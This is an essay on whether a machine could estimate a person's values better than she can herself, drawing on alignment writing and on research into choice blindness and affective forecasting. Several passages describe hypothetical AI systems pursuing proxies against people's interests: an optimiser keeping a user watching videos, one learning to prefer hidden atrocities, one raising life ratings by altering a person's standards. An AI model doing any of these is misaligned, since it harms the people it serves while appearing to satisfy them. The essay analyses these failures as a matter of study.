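# Letting a machine work out what a person values: prediction, introspection and simpler proxies

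## The proposal and the argument for it

People often find it hard to say what they value, and they misjudge which outcomes will satisfy them. One proposal is to hand part of that judgement to a machine, which would collect data about a person, estimate how good various outcomes would be by that person's own standards, and then give advice or act on the estimate. The argument for this is that a system with enough data might be more accurate than introspection, the inward judgement by which people ordinarily decide what they want, feel or value. The main danger is that the machine computes something easier that only resembles the person's values. Much of the vocabulary comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the questions also belong to psychology and moral philosophy.

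### Choosing and wanting

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in A and asks his helper for that box, but the helper knows that it is in B. The example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI ought to aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A a "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B without knowing it.

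Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if the helper hands over A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because of a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. These descriptions all agree in Fred's case, so it doesn't matter which of them defines what he wants.

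Disappointment, hindsight and informed choice agree less readily for Maya, an invented person who will be the example from here on. Maya watches videos late into the night on 73 of 100 evenings, and says she would rather sleep. She is also deciding whether to take a job in another city. Unlike Fred with his boxes, she is not missing a fact when she stays up, because she knows at eleven o'clock that she will be tired in the morning. She is missing many facts about the job, but learning them might not settle whether she should take it. She could be miserable in the new city for a year and glad of the move after five, or she could stay and be just as glad. The three tests could then each favour a different answer, so anyone asking a machine to find out "what Maya wants" would need to specify which one they meant.

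### World-states, value functions, predictors, proxies and optimisers

Loose vocabulary causes problems in this subject. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on aligning AI with human values for rarely trying to define values. The argument here depends mostly on five terms.

A *world-state* is a complete way things could turn out, including facts the person never learns. Suppose Maya moves, and her father tells her on the phone that he is managing well. The world-state in which he is managing well differs from the one in which he is lying, even if she never finds out which is true.

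A *value function* is a rule that scores each world-state by how good it is according to a person's own values. If V is Maya's value function, V(w₁) > V(w₂) means that world-state w₁ is better than world-state w₂ by her values, whatever she would say if asked.

A *predictor* is a system that estimates a person's value function, or their answers and choices, from data about them. The two kinds of estimate can differ greatly. For example, a program that guesses "videos" every night predicts Maya's behaviour correctly on 73 evenings out of 100, but treating its output as an estimate of V would lead to the conclusion that she ought to stay up every night.

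A *proxy* is an easier-to-compute quantity that someone uses in place of a person's values. An *optimiser* is anything that searches many options for the one with the highest score, such as a person with a spreadsheet or a program choosing the next video. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates both with a story. A user whose mother is inside a burning building has a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes an outcome more likely the better it scores on a formula the user enters. The user enters her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body a long way. This outcome scores well, but the user had only thought of outcomes in which moving her farther from the building also meant rescuing her.

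A procedure does not predict values just because someone calls it a predictor of values. Yudkowsky remarks in the 2004 essay that someone could give that name to a process that models Fred being replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

### Hard to write down, but perhaps computable

Nobody could write out V for Maya. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses shopping to show why. A buyer cares about price, safety, elegance, sustainability, the effort of getting the product home, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. Even if the list stopped at 24 criteria, the buyer would have to put a number on elegance, decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and allow for the possibility that the criteria don't simply add up. If each criterion were just a yes or no, there would still be 2²⁴, or about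 16.8 million, combinations to rank. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they use, so they cannot state them.

A machine might still be able to compute the function. Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that because a brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce every judgement the brain's owner would make, though the program might be extremely long. Learning offers a way to obtain a program that nobody can write. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compares this to recognising pictures of cats. A programmer has little hope of writing the rule that picks them out, but can build a system that learns it from examples.

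This argument establishes less than it seems to, because it concerns only the judgements a person would make. Fred's judgement was "box A", and a perfect copy of his brain would ask for box A too. To get from his judgements to his value function, someone has to add the missing facts and, in harder cases, decide which facts to add and how much to improve his reasoning. Knowing that the brain is finite doesn't help with those decisions. Theories of extrapolated volition, on which a person's values are what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better, are attempts to specify how to make them.

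Heylighen rejects computability outright. He argues that real decisions depend on so many interacting variables that no physical computer could map and evaluate all the outcomes, so a complete utility function (the economist's term for such a scoring rule) is impossible to specify. This is surely right as an objection to a table listing every outcome, but a rule does not need one. A short program can multiply any two numbers it receives without storing all the products. His objection has more force against claims that an optimiser has found the best of all world-states, or that a machine can read in even one complete world-state. A working predictor would score a description, such as "better pay, four hours from her father", which leaves out nearly everything, so we should not expect exact scores even if the rule is computable in principle.

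### The six premises

In these terms, the argument for the proposal consists of six claims, and a critic could deny any one of them while accepting some of the others.

1. There is a fact about which world-states would satisfy the person.
2. The person tracks that fact imperfectly.
3. A machine could track it better than the person does.
4. The data available are enough for the machine to learn it.
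5. The machine's estimate stays good when an optimiser uses it to choose among outcomes.
6. The person has reason to rely on the estimate.

If all six hold, Maya should let the machine guide at least some of her decisions, including some where she would at first have judged differently. In the story of the boxes, they hold almost by stipulation: the diamond is in B, Fred is wrong about it, the helper is right, and there are only two options. We can't assume any of this in Maya's case.

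There is dispute over whether there is a fact to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent formal object can completely represent human values because of value pluralism, roughly the view that people hold several values with no common measure. Someone who accepts this can still accept the proposal. Maya's values might make collapsing from exhaustion worse than either city but leave the two cities unranked, and she could still misjudge the part that her values do settle. But if a machine gave each city a precise score, part of that answer would have no basis in her values.

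The proposal is plausible only because it claims that a machine could do better than the person, not that it would always be right. If Maya judged questions like the job correctly six times in ten, a predictor that was right seven times in ten would be an improvement. But this is hard to test, because a researcher would have to compare the predictor's output with Maya's answers, her choices or her later ratings of how things went, and Premise 2 is that her own judgement is unreliable. Worse introspection would make it easier for a machine to do better than Maya, but also harder for anyone to show that it had.

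More data of the same kind may not help either. Her 73 evenings are equally consistent with her valuing the videos more than she admits and with her valuing sleep but repeatedly failing to act on it. Ten thousand evenings, about 27 years' worth, would narrow the percentage to within about one point but still wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The Outcome Pump shows that premise 5 requires more than accuracy on familiar cases. A formula can rank ordinary outcomes well but make a disastrous error in ranking an extraordinary one, and an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. *The Specification Trap* claims more generally that optimising towards any fixed formal statement of values will not keep a system aligned as it grows more capable, meets new conditions and acts more autonomously. The paper objects to keeping the statement fixed, and does not advise developers to stop using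 human feedback to train AI systems that serve as tools.

Even an accurate estimate might not give Maya enough reason to follow it. Fred's helper could, for example, advise him to ask for B, open both boxes so that he can look, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. The helper knows the same things in every case, but the options differ in how much they leave to Fred. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter between friends. He added that different precautions apply to machines.

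### Knowing someone's values and acting on them

A system may be able to describe exactly what Maya values and still pursue something else. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on its objective function. If that function is hours watched, having an accurate model of Maya's wish to sleep elsewhere in the system doesn't change the goal, and might even help the system keep her awake.

In a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky insists he has always argued that the complexity of human values matters because of what a superintelligent machine would have to want. He never held, he writes, that such a machine would fail to predict or understand those values. His colleague Rob Bensinger described it as a genie that knows but doesn't care. As Barnett reads him, the genie cares a great deal about the function its makers gave it, but not about what they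 meant. MIRI's 2017 agenda draws a parallel with people, who do not suddenly turn against contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction.

Barnett accepts the distinction but thinks it hides a change in the evidence. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to describe two tasks as hard, producing an explicit function that matches human judgements of outcomes and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He holds that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, had come close to doing the first, because a user can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. It matters to him that the model gives its answer openly, since a machine that only understood human values might lie about them or keep silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His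 evidence is that the model gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and follows the intention behind an instruction. This is a fair observation about everyday use, but it falls well short of a measurement.

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests, because Barnett rejects the reading that Yudkowsky's note attacks. They still differ over how much an openly readable function helps. In Barnett's favour, a designer who has such a function can at least try to use it as the goal. In Yudkowsky's favour, training for accurate prediction removes false beliefs, because they produce errors, but it does not correct goals in the same way, because a system with the wrong goal can still predict well. Developers also use training that penalises bad behaviour, but it is uncertain whether this changes what the system pursues in situations unlike the training. Yudkowsky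 and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are pessimistic. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say they mostly expect that AIs will not acquire a preference just because the concept appears in their training text.

Heylighen, by contrast, argues that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, does not apply to language models. In his view, they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and they need those values to tell what is relevant to a question. He also denies that they have any goals beyond those a user's prompt supplies. Yudkowsky could grant that the models contain human values, since the disagreement is about whether those values govern what the models do.

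Two experiments bear on this, but neither settles it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, with each option expressing one of ten basic values. When told to pick the option that best fitted a named value, four language models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. When told instead to answer as a person who held that value, they did slightly worse, by up to 6.6%. The gap was larger between the values ten models reported on a questionnaire and the values their choices expressed, which had a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants. Both figures are rough because each correlation covers only ten values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found a similar mismatch between stated values and generated dialogue across 4,941 scenarios,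 even when the models reasoned explicitly first. But both teams studied models answering prompts, while Yudkowsky's worry concerns a system that searches hard for the highest score.

Another difference is that Barnett asks for judgements about as good as an average person's, whereas Maya's proposal requires judgements about her that are better than her own. Huang and colleagues found that the models' combined choices matched the average of their human participants almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Any two models also agreed almost completely, while pairs of people ranged from close agreement (0.98) to strong opposition (−0.79). A machine can therefore match people on average and still be badly wrong about Maya. The team did not test whether the models could predict a particular person if asked.

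## What it means for an outcome to satisfy a person

Premise 1 is that there is a fact about which world-states would satisfy Maya. But "satisfy" can mean several things, and whoever builds a predictor has to pick one meaning before collecting data.

### Four things to predict

A predictor could estimate any of the following:

1. what Maya would choose if someone offered her the options;
2. how good or bad she would feel from moment to moment;
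3. how she would rate her life as a whole;
4. whether the things she desires are in fact the case.

Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how many AI researchers have followed them. Life ratings usually come from a survey question that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) describes this as the leading measure of well-being among researchers and policymakers. Unlike choices and life ratings, the satisfaction of Maya's desires depends on things outside her mind and behaviour, so a predictor would need to know both what she wants and what is happening in places she can't see.

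A person's choices, mood and rating of her own life can each favor a different option. Suppose Maya has a third option in her job decision, which is to take the new job, rent a room in the other city during the week, and come home at weekends. She would choose this because it puts off the question of leaving, and without it she would stay. Her mood over the next five years would be best if she stayed near her friends and worst if she split her week. She would rate her life highest if she moved outright and lowest if she stayed and felt she had missed her chance.

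She most wants her father to be safe, and after that she wants more worthwhile work, which the new job offers. If she moves, he will live with his sister and be safe. If she stays, she will visit most evenings and he will also be safe. If she splits her week, he will insist on living alone, fall several times, and hide the falls from her at weekends.

| What the predictor estimates | Best | Middle | Worst |
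|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | Split the week | Stay | Move |
| Her feelings | Stay | Move | Split the week |
| Her rating of her life | Move | Split the week | Stay |
| Whether her desires are met | Move | Stay | Split the week |

Four predictors could each be perfectly accurate here and still give four different rankings.

There is evidence that feelings and ratings differ outside this invented example too. Plant notes that survey measures of happiness and of life satisfaction give different results. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on small-town residents who lead pleasant lives but are dissatisfied because they long for the city. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports that people's evaluations of their lives rise steadily with income. This finding comes from comparing people on different incomes, so we can't infer from it how a pay rise would affect Maya. Even so,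 a predictor trained on such ratings would probably favour the better-paid job.

### Problems with choices, ratings and desires

Choices are the easiest of the four to record, but they can mislead badly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children point at one of two trays, knowing they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive two. Anyone who took the pointing as a preference would conclude they wanted fewer treats. Sotala also cites neuroscience research that separates "wanting", which resembles craving, from "liking", and reports that some interventions suppress one without the other. Maya could therefore crave another video without enjoying it much.

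Adults also choose things that are worse for them without making a mistake. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) gives an example in which you and a friend both want the last slice of pizza. You say you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening but wouldn't change your decision, because you think it was right and selfless. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only satisfying the attraction makes a person better off.

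The pizza case shows that an outcome can be better by your values but worse for you. Maya's value function V could rank an outcome highly even if it makes her worse off in some way. Philosophers of well-being usually ask the narrower question of how well her life goes for her.

Life ratings have a different weakness, which is that they depend on a person's standards as well as their circumstances. Plant imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England. If his own verdict settles how well his life is going, he has gone from the best possible life to the worst overnight, although only his opinion has changed. Plant still thinks ratings are useful evidence about well-being. But a machine that aimed for high ratings could get them by changing Maya's standards instead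 of her circumstances.

A builder who turns to desires instead has to decide which ones count. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives you a strong desire for another injection every morning. You have a free supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction improves your life. An app that gave Maya a craving for videos each night and then satisfied it would improve hers in the same way. Parfit suggested counting only *global* desires, which concern your life as a whole or a large part of it. Other philosophers count only what a person would desire if better informed.

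### Feeling satisfied and having what one wants

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a device that gives its user a pleasant simulated life. Suppose Maya plugs in and believes that her father is safe and her work is going brilliantly. She feels wonderful and would rate her life 10 out of 10. In reality, her father is alone and she has no job. A predictor of feelings or ratings would rank this outcome near the top, but a predictor that checked whether her desires were met would rank it near the bottom.

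Plant reports a more familiar case from the philosopher L. W. Sumner. A person is content with life only because they don't know that their partner is unfaithful, and would be deeply dissatisfied if they found out. Sumner thinks well-being depends on people's satisfaction with their own lives, but he requires that this satisfaction would survive learning the facts, so on his view this person is not doing well. Besides the person's answer to a survey, a predictor built on Sumner's theory would need to know about the affair and how the person would react to the news.

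Hedonists, who hold that well-being is pleasant experience, can reply that the person in the machine is better off. They can say that if Maya refuses to plug in, she only shows that she cares about things besides her own well-being, just as you did when you let your friend have the last slice of pizza. I think this is a reasonable defence of hedonism, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to estimate V from her feelings. If Maya cares whether her father is really safe, her value function has to depend on whether he is.

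### Whether she has to know

A theory based on desires alone seems to count too many things as benefits. In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger on a train who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. He does recover, but you never meet him again or hear of it. If satisfying a desire is enough to benefit you, his recovery has made your life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

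One way to avoid this is to count only desires about one's own life. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, objects with the case of an author living under a repressive regime. A friend smuggles his manuscript abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, but the news never reaches him. The author's desire was about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he doesn't benefit any more than you benefit from the stranger's recovery. In both cases, the person doesn't know that their desire has been satisfied. Forrester therefore proposes that a person benefits from a satisfied desire at a given time only if, at that time, they are aware both that they have the desire and that the thing they desire is the case.

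An earlier theory of Heathwood's, which Forrester criticizes, requires only that a person believe their desire is satisfied. If satisfied desires are enough, Maya benefits from her father being safe whether or not she hears about it. If belief is enough, she benefits from thinking he is safe even when he is lying on the kitchen floor. On Forrester's view, she benefits only if he is safe and she knows it.

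Forrester objects that the belief view makes self-deception a good way to improve one's life, since it is often easier to believe that a desire is satisfied than to satisfy it. He also argues against the view that satisfied desires are enough, by imagining someone whose desires are all satisfied but who believes that none are. This person is miserable every day, and it would be odd to call their life perfect.

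The philosopher Yu has another explanation for such cases. People who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it, so someone who gets it without knowing has one satisfied desire and one frustrated desire. Forrester answers with two people who each want the number of atoms in their universe to be prime. Neither can find out, but the number is prime in only one of the two universes. If this desire has a strength of 10 and the desire to know the answer has a strength of 1, Yu's account gives the lucky person 10 − 1 = 9 and the unlucky one −10 − 1 = −11. Forrester finds it absurd that one of them is so much better off when neither knows the answer. But Yu could reasonably say that this assumes what Forrester is trying to prove. Forrester's example of a dog is harder for Yu to answer. The dog wants its owner to be home and doesn't know that she is hiding in the bathroom.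 It seems no better off until it finds her, but Yu can't explain this by a frustrated desire to know, because the dog presumably has no concept of knowledge.

This dispute is about what benefits a person, and Maya can say what she values without settling it. She could agree that she gains nothing from the stranger's unreported recovery and still prefer the world-state in which he recovers. A predictor of V should therefore count her father's safety even if she never learns of it. If Forrester is right, a predictor of her well-being should count it only when she knows, which would be an extra reason to recommend that she phone her aunt.

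Forrester also argues that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they have the desire at the time. Someone who wanted to be an astronaut only as a child doesn't benefit from becoming one now. This complicates Maya's decision, because moving might change what she wants. A predictor of her well-being would have to forecast her future desires and whether they will be satisfied.

### The pointers problem

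If the builder decides to predict whether Maya's desires are met, the machine has to work out which things in the world her desires are about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem in his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

Wentworth starts with an idealised person who always chooses the action a with the highest expected value, E[u(X) | a]. Here u is the person's value function, and X stands for the variables in their own model of the world. Most of these variables are *latent*, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Maya, for instance, can't observe that her father is managing well, so she infers it from his voice and the state of his kitchen. She values his managing well, and her inference is only how she finds out about it.

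Suppose the machine has a different and more accurate model of the world. It might track his falls, heart rate, shopping and phone calls, but have no variable for "managing well". Using Maya's model would reproduce her mistakes, while using the machine's own model would improve its predictions but may leave her value function without defined inputs. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, although an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. Trees are much easier to match between models, because they are a recurring pattern that even a very different model would probably represent.

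Wentworth also shows how a machine could get the translation wrong without anyone noticing. In the example, the machine shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures rarely show it. The person marks down only the worlds where a mass grave appears in a picture, so the machine learns to prefer hidden genocides to visible ones. It has learned what affects the person's estimate of each world, but the person cares about the worlds themselves. Having people rank the machine's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the effects.

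Language models may make part of the translation easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these models approximate the meaning of many evaluative words by imitating human text, although they are still limited in reasoning with combinations of concepts. A language model may therefore approximate well what people usually mean by "managing well". Maya may mean something more particular, such as that her father still cooks for himself and isn't ashamed of needing help, but the machine could prompt her to specify this.

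Judging whether an outcome satisfies a person is harder when the world changes in a way that her concepts never allowed for. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, with no upper limit. Once there were aeroplanes, it was unclear whether every flight was a trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule made sense because it did landowners little harm and allowed a new kind of travel. But we can only see this if we know why people wanted the old rule, and a list of their preferences doesn't include the reasons. Similarly, Maya's past choices might show that she wants her father to live independently without showing whether living in a flat full of sensors would count as independent.

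### When there may be nothing to predict

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have complete value functions of the kind we have so far assumed for Maya. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and they model this in three stages. Maya first *evaluates* each option by several standards, such as what it means for her career and for her father. She then *commensurates* these evaluations, or weighs them against each other, in a way that can depend on the context. Finally, she *decides*. If she does the weighing only when the job offer arrives, she had no finished preference beforehand for a machine to find.

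There could still have been a fact, just as a bill has a total before the diner adds it up. The problem is more serious if the result of Maya's weighing depends on something she would consider irrelevant. Suppose she would accept the job if the letter mentioned the salary first and decline if it mentioned the distance first. If she thought it over and still had no reason to trust one answer more than the other, it is hard to see what would make either correct.

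The weighing may also give no result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country, where the person is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. These options may be good and bad in such different ways that the person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments as evidence that people have such gaps.

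It is tempting to say that options with a gap between them are just roughly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang has an argument against this, which Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs using two desserts. You taste apple pie and lemon sorbet, and find neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier. If the plain pie and the sorbet were exactly equal, the pie with cream would have to beat the sorbet:

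if V(pie) = V(sorbet) and V(pie with cream) > V(pie), then V(pie with cream) > V(sorbet).

But if the cream doesn't settle the matter, the pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equal to it. Chang says that the two are *on a par*, meaning that we can compare them even though none of these three relations holds. No function that gives each dessert a single number can represent this. Maya can try the same test by adding £500 a year to the salary in the new city. If moving and staying were equal before, the extra money should make moving the better choice.

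The obvious objection is that Maya may just be unsure which option is better. If one might be much better than the other but she doesn't know which, £500 won't remove her doubt, even though there is a right answer. Chang chose desserts to meet this objection, since someone who has tasted both has authority over which tastes better to them. This is fairly convincing for desserts, but it works poorly for jobs, where Maya lacks many facts. A supporter of the proposal could also question the dessert case, since Premise 2 is that people's judgements about what satisfies them are imperfect. Chang's argument makes it plausible that some choices have no best option, but gives no reliable way to tell which ones.

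Chang also thinks that when the reasons an agent already has don't settle a hard choice, the agent can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. Maya might make herself someone for whom living near her father comes first. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, because only people can make such commitments. He adds that machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to a single number. I think this overstates the limits on machines. A machine could predict which commitment Maya would make, although this wouldn't show that the option was better before she committed to it. It could also represent her values without giving every option a single score.

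### What a predictor should report

Premise 1 can hold for many of Maya's comparisons and fail for some, such as the one between the two cities. A predictor would then need a way to report the comparisons where the premise holds and leave the others open.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention representations that allow for this, including value functions that return an interval instead of a number. On an invented scale of 0 to 100, a machine might give collapse 5 to 15, moving 60 to 72, and staying 62 to 70. If it ranks two outcomes only when their intervals don't overlap, it puts collapse last and doesn't rank the two cities against each other. If it used single scores instead, say 66.2 for moving and 66.0 for staying, it would imply a reason to move that isn't in Maya's values.

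However, overlapping intervals could mean either that Maya's values leave the question open or that the machine doesn't know enough. The report should distinguish these because they call for different responses. "There is a 50% chance that moving is better and a 50% chance that staying is better" gives her a reason to find out more, perhaps by spending a month in the new city. "There is an 80% chance that neither is better by your values" suggests that she can stop looking for the right answer and decide which life she wants to commit to. The second figure would be difficult to estimate well. One sign that her values leave the question open would be that her judgement stayed unsettled as she learned more of the relevant facts, but this could also happen if she were still missing the decisive fact.

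Goodman points out that a hard choice needn't be an important one, so the machine would have to allow for "no ranking" in small decisions too. It should also report which of the four things it has estimated, and whether it is describing what is good for Maya or what is good by her values. If she does move, it shouldn't record that moving was at least as good as staying, because people have to choose even when there is no ranking.

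## How well people know what will satisfy them

Maya could misreport how she feels tonight, give the wrong reason for having watched another video, or mispredict how she would feel after a year in the new city. Reporting a present feeling, explaining a choice and forecasting a reaction are different abilities, and people are much better at some of them than at others. Premise 2, that people imperfectly track what would satisfy them, therefore needs to be tested separately for each ability.

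### Explaining a choice

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it might have mattered when interviewers asked.

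Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice using common ideas about what usually causes such choices, which an onlooker could use just as well. As evidence, they described an experiment in which students judged a job applicant from her file. The experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students' reports of how each detail had affected them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. The reports had little to do with the measured effects, except when the students were judging her intelligence.

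A shopper's explanation would mislead a predictor even if the last pair really did seem softer to her and she was wrong only about why it seemed so. A machine that believed her would conclude that she likes softer stockings, when she had shown only a tendency to pick the last item.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 13% of these trials. Including people who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Those who didn't notice gave reasons for choices they had never made,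 and these were about as detailed and confident as the reasons people gave for real choices. One participant said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

These were quick choices between strangers' faces, where most people probably had only a mild preference. Maya would notice if someone swapped her acceptance letter for a refusal. But the experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose as they did. If Maya says she stayed up because she needed to unwind, a machine should treat that as one hypothesis about her 73 evenings.

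### Reporting a feeling

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows more than an observer about her current sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans, and about what she is attending to. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes part of this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people often make mistakes about their own current experience, including their emotions.

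People report their feelings more reliably at the time than from memory. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of research on predicting feelings, describes patients who judged the total pain of a colonoscopy just after the procedure. Their judgements depended on the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. A machine would therefore get a more accurate picture of how Maya's evenings feel by asking her on many evenings than by asking once at the end of the year.

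Research on how well people forecast their feelings also depends on reports of current feelings, because psychologists count a forecast as wrong when it differs from what the person later says she feels.

### Forecasting a feeling

An *affective forecast* is a prediction of how a future event will make one feel. People usually predict correctly whether the feeling will be good or bad. In their 2003 review, *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert point out that people would otherwise put on down coats on hot days to be comfortable.

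People do worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of kidney patients who expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, a year after a transplant, but it rose by 15. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people rated their mood on a scale from −2 to +2. The patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8, but the healthy people thought they would be at −0.4 if they were patients. The patients also overestimated the difference, predicting a mood of 1.2 if they were healthy.

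The transplant study is better evidence because it compared people's forecasts with their own later ratings. The dialysis study compared two groups, and illness may change how people use a rating scale. A patient might call a day "good" that she would have called "fair" before she became ill.

People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to events, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the *impact bias*. They give two causes. One is *focalism*, in which people think about the event and forget how much else will be going on. The other is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of an event and recover from it, especially a bad one. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues demonstrated this failure to anticipate recovery in six studies in *Immune Neglect* (1998).

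Two studies in the Happier Lives Institute's review show how focalism might affect a decision like Maya's. People in California and the American Midwest reported nearly the same life satisfaction, but both groups, thinking about the weather, expected Californians to be about 0.6 points higher on an 11-point scale. In the other study, students about to be randomly assigned to a dormitory expected the building to affect their happiness more than the people in it would, though when asked directly they said the people mattered more. They focused on the buildings because the buildings differed much more than the social life did. Maya may likewise give too much weight to whatever differs most obviously between her two cities.

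People often draw the wrong lesson from experience, so it doesn't reliably correct these errors. After their operations, the transplant patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time, so the operation seemed to have helped them more than it had.

People can also underestimate how strongly they will feel. In the two experiments in *Feelings Not Forgone*, some people declined a gamble and then learned how it would have turned out. Those who would have won felt worse than they had expected, and those who would have lost felt better. If Maya turns down the job and then hears that the person who took it is thriving, she may mind more than she expects.

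### How much of the error comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) doubt that people are as bad at forecasting their feelings as these results suggest. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, they argued from a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) and new experiments that much of the measured bias comes from asking people to predict one thing and then measuring another. For example, a researcher might ask a voter how happy she will be if her candidate wins, and after the election ask how happy she is in general. The voter has the election in mind when she answers the first question, but her second answer also takes in her job and her health. When both questions are about the event, people predict the intensity of their feelings fairly well.

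Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, miscoded some results and pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered that, even with the exclusions and recodings their critics had recommended, forecasts remained more accurate for feelings about the event, or for feelings immediately after it, than for feelings in general after a delay.

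Later studies mostly suggest that the accuracy of people's forecasts depends on which aspect of their feelings they are predicting. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, followed 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 US citizens after the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted the intensity of their emotion better than its frequency or their overall mood. They overestimated how much the event would affect their mood, and this error grew as time passed.

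*Using emotion to guide decisions* describes a similar result for 178 medical students waiting to hear where they would do their hospital training. On a scale from 1 to 9, they predicted an average intensity of 7.64 for their happiness about the result, and later reported 7.53. They expected to spend about 69% of the day in a happy mood, but reported 62%. The typical student's intensity forecast was off by 0.89 points, more than the averages suggest, because some students guessed too high and others too low. Nearly all of them thought they had got good news, and their forecasts were less accurate when they got a place lower on their list.

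Even if Levine is right and Maya can predict fairly well how much it will hurt when she misses her friends, to decide about the job she also needs to know what her ordinary evenings will be like in two years. Suppose she correctly predicts that missing her friends will lower her mood by 40 points out of 100 whenever she thinks about them. If she expects to think about them half the time, she will predict an average loss of 40 × 0.5 = 20 points. If she actually thinks about them a tenth of the time, the average loss will be 40 × 0.1 = 4 points, so her estimate will be five times too high.

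### When a wrong forecast leads to a wrong choice

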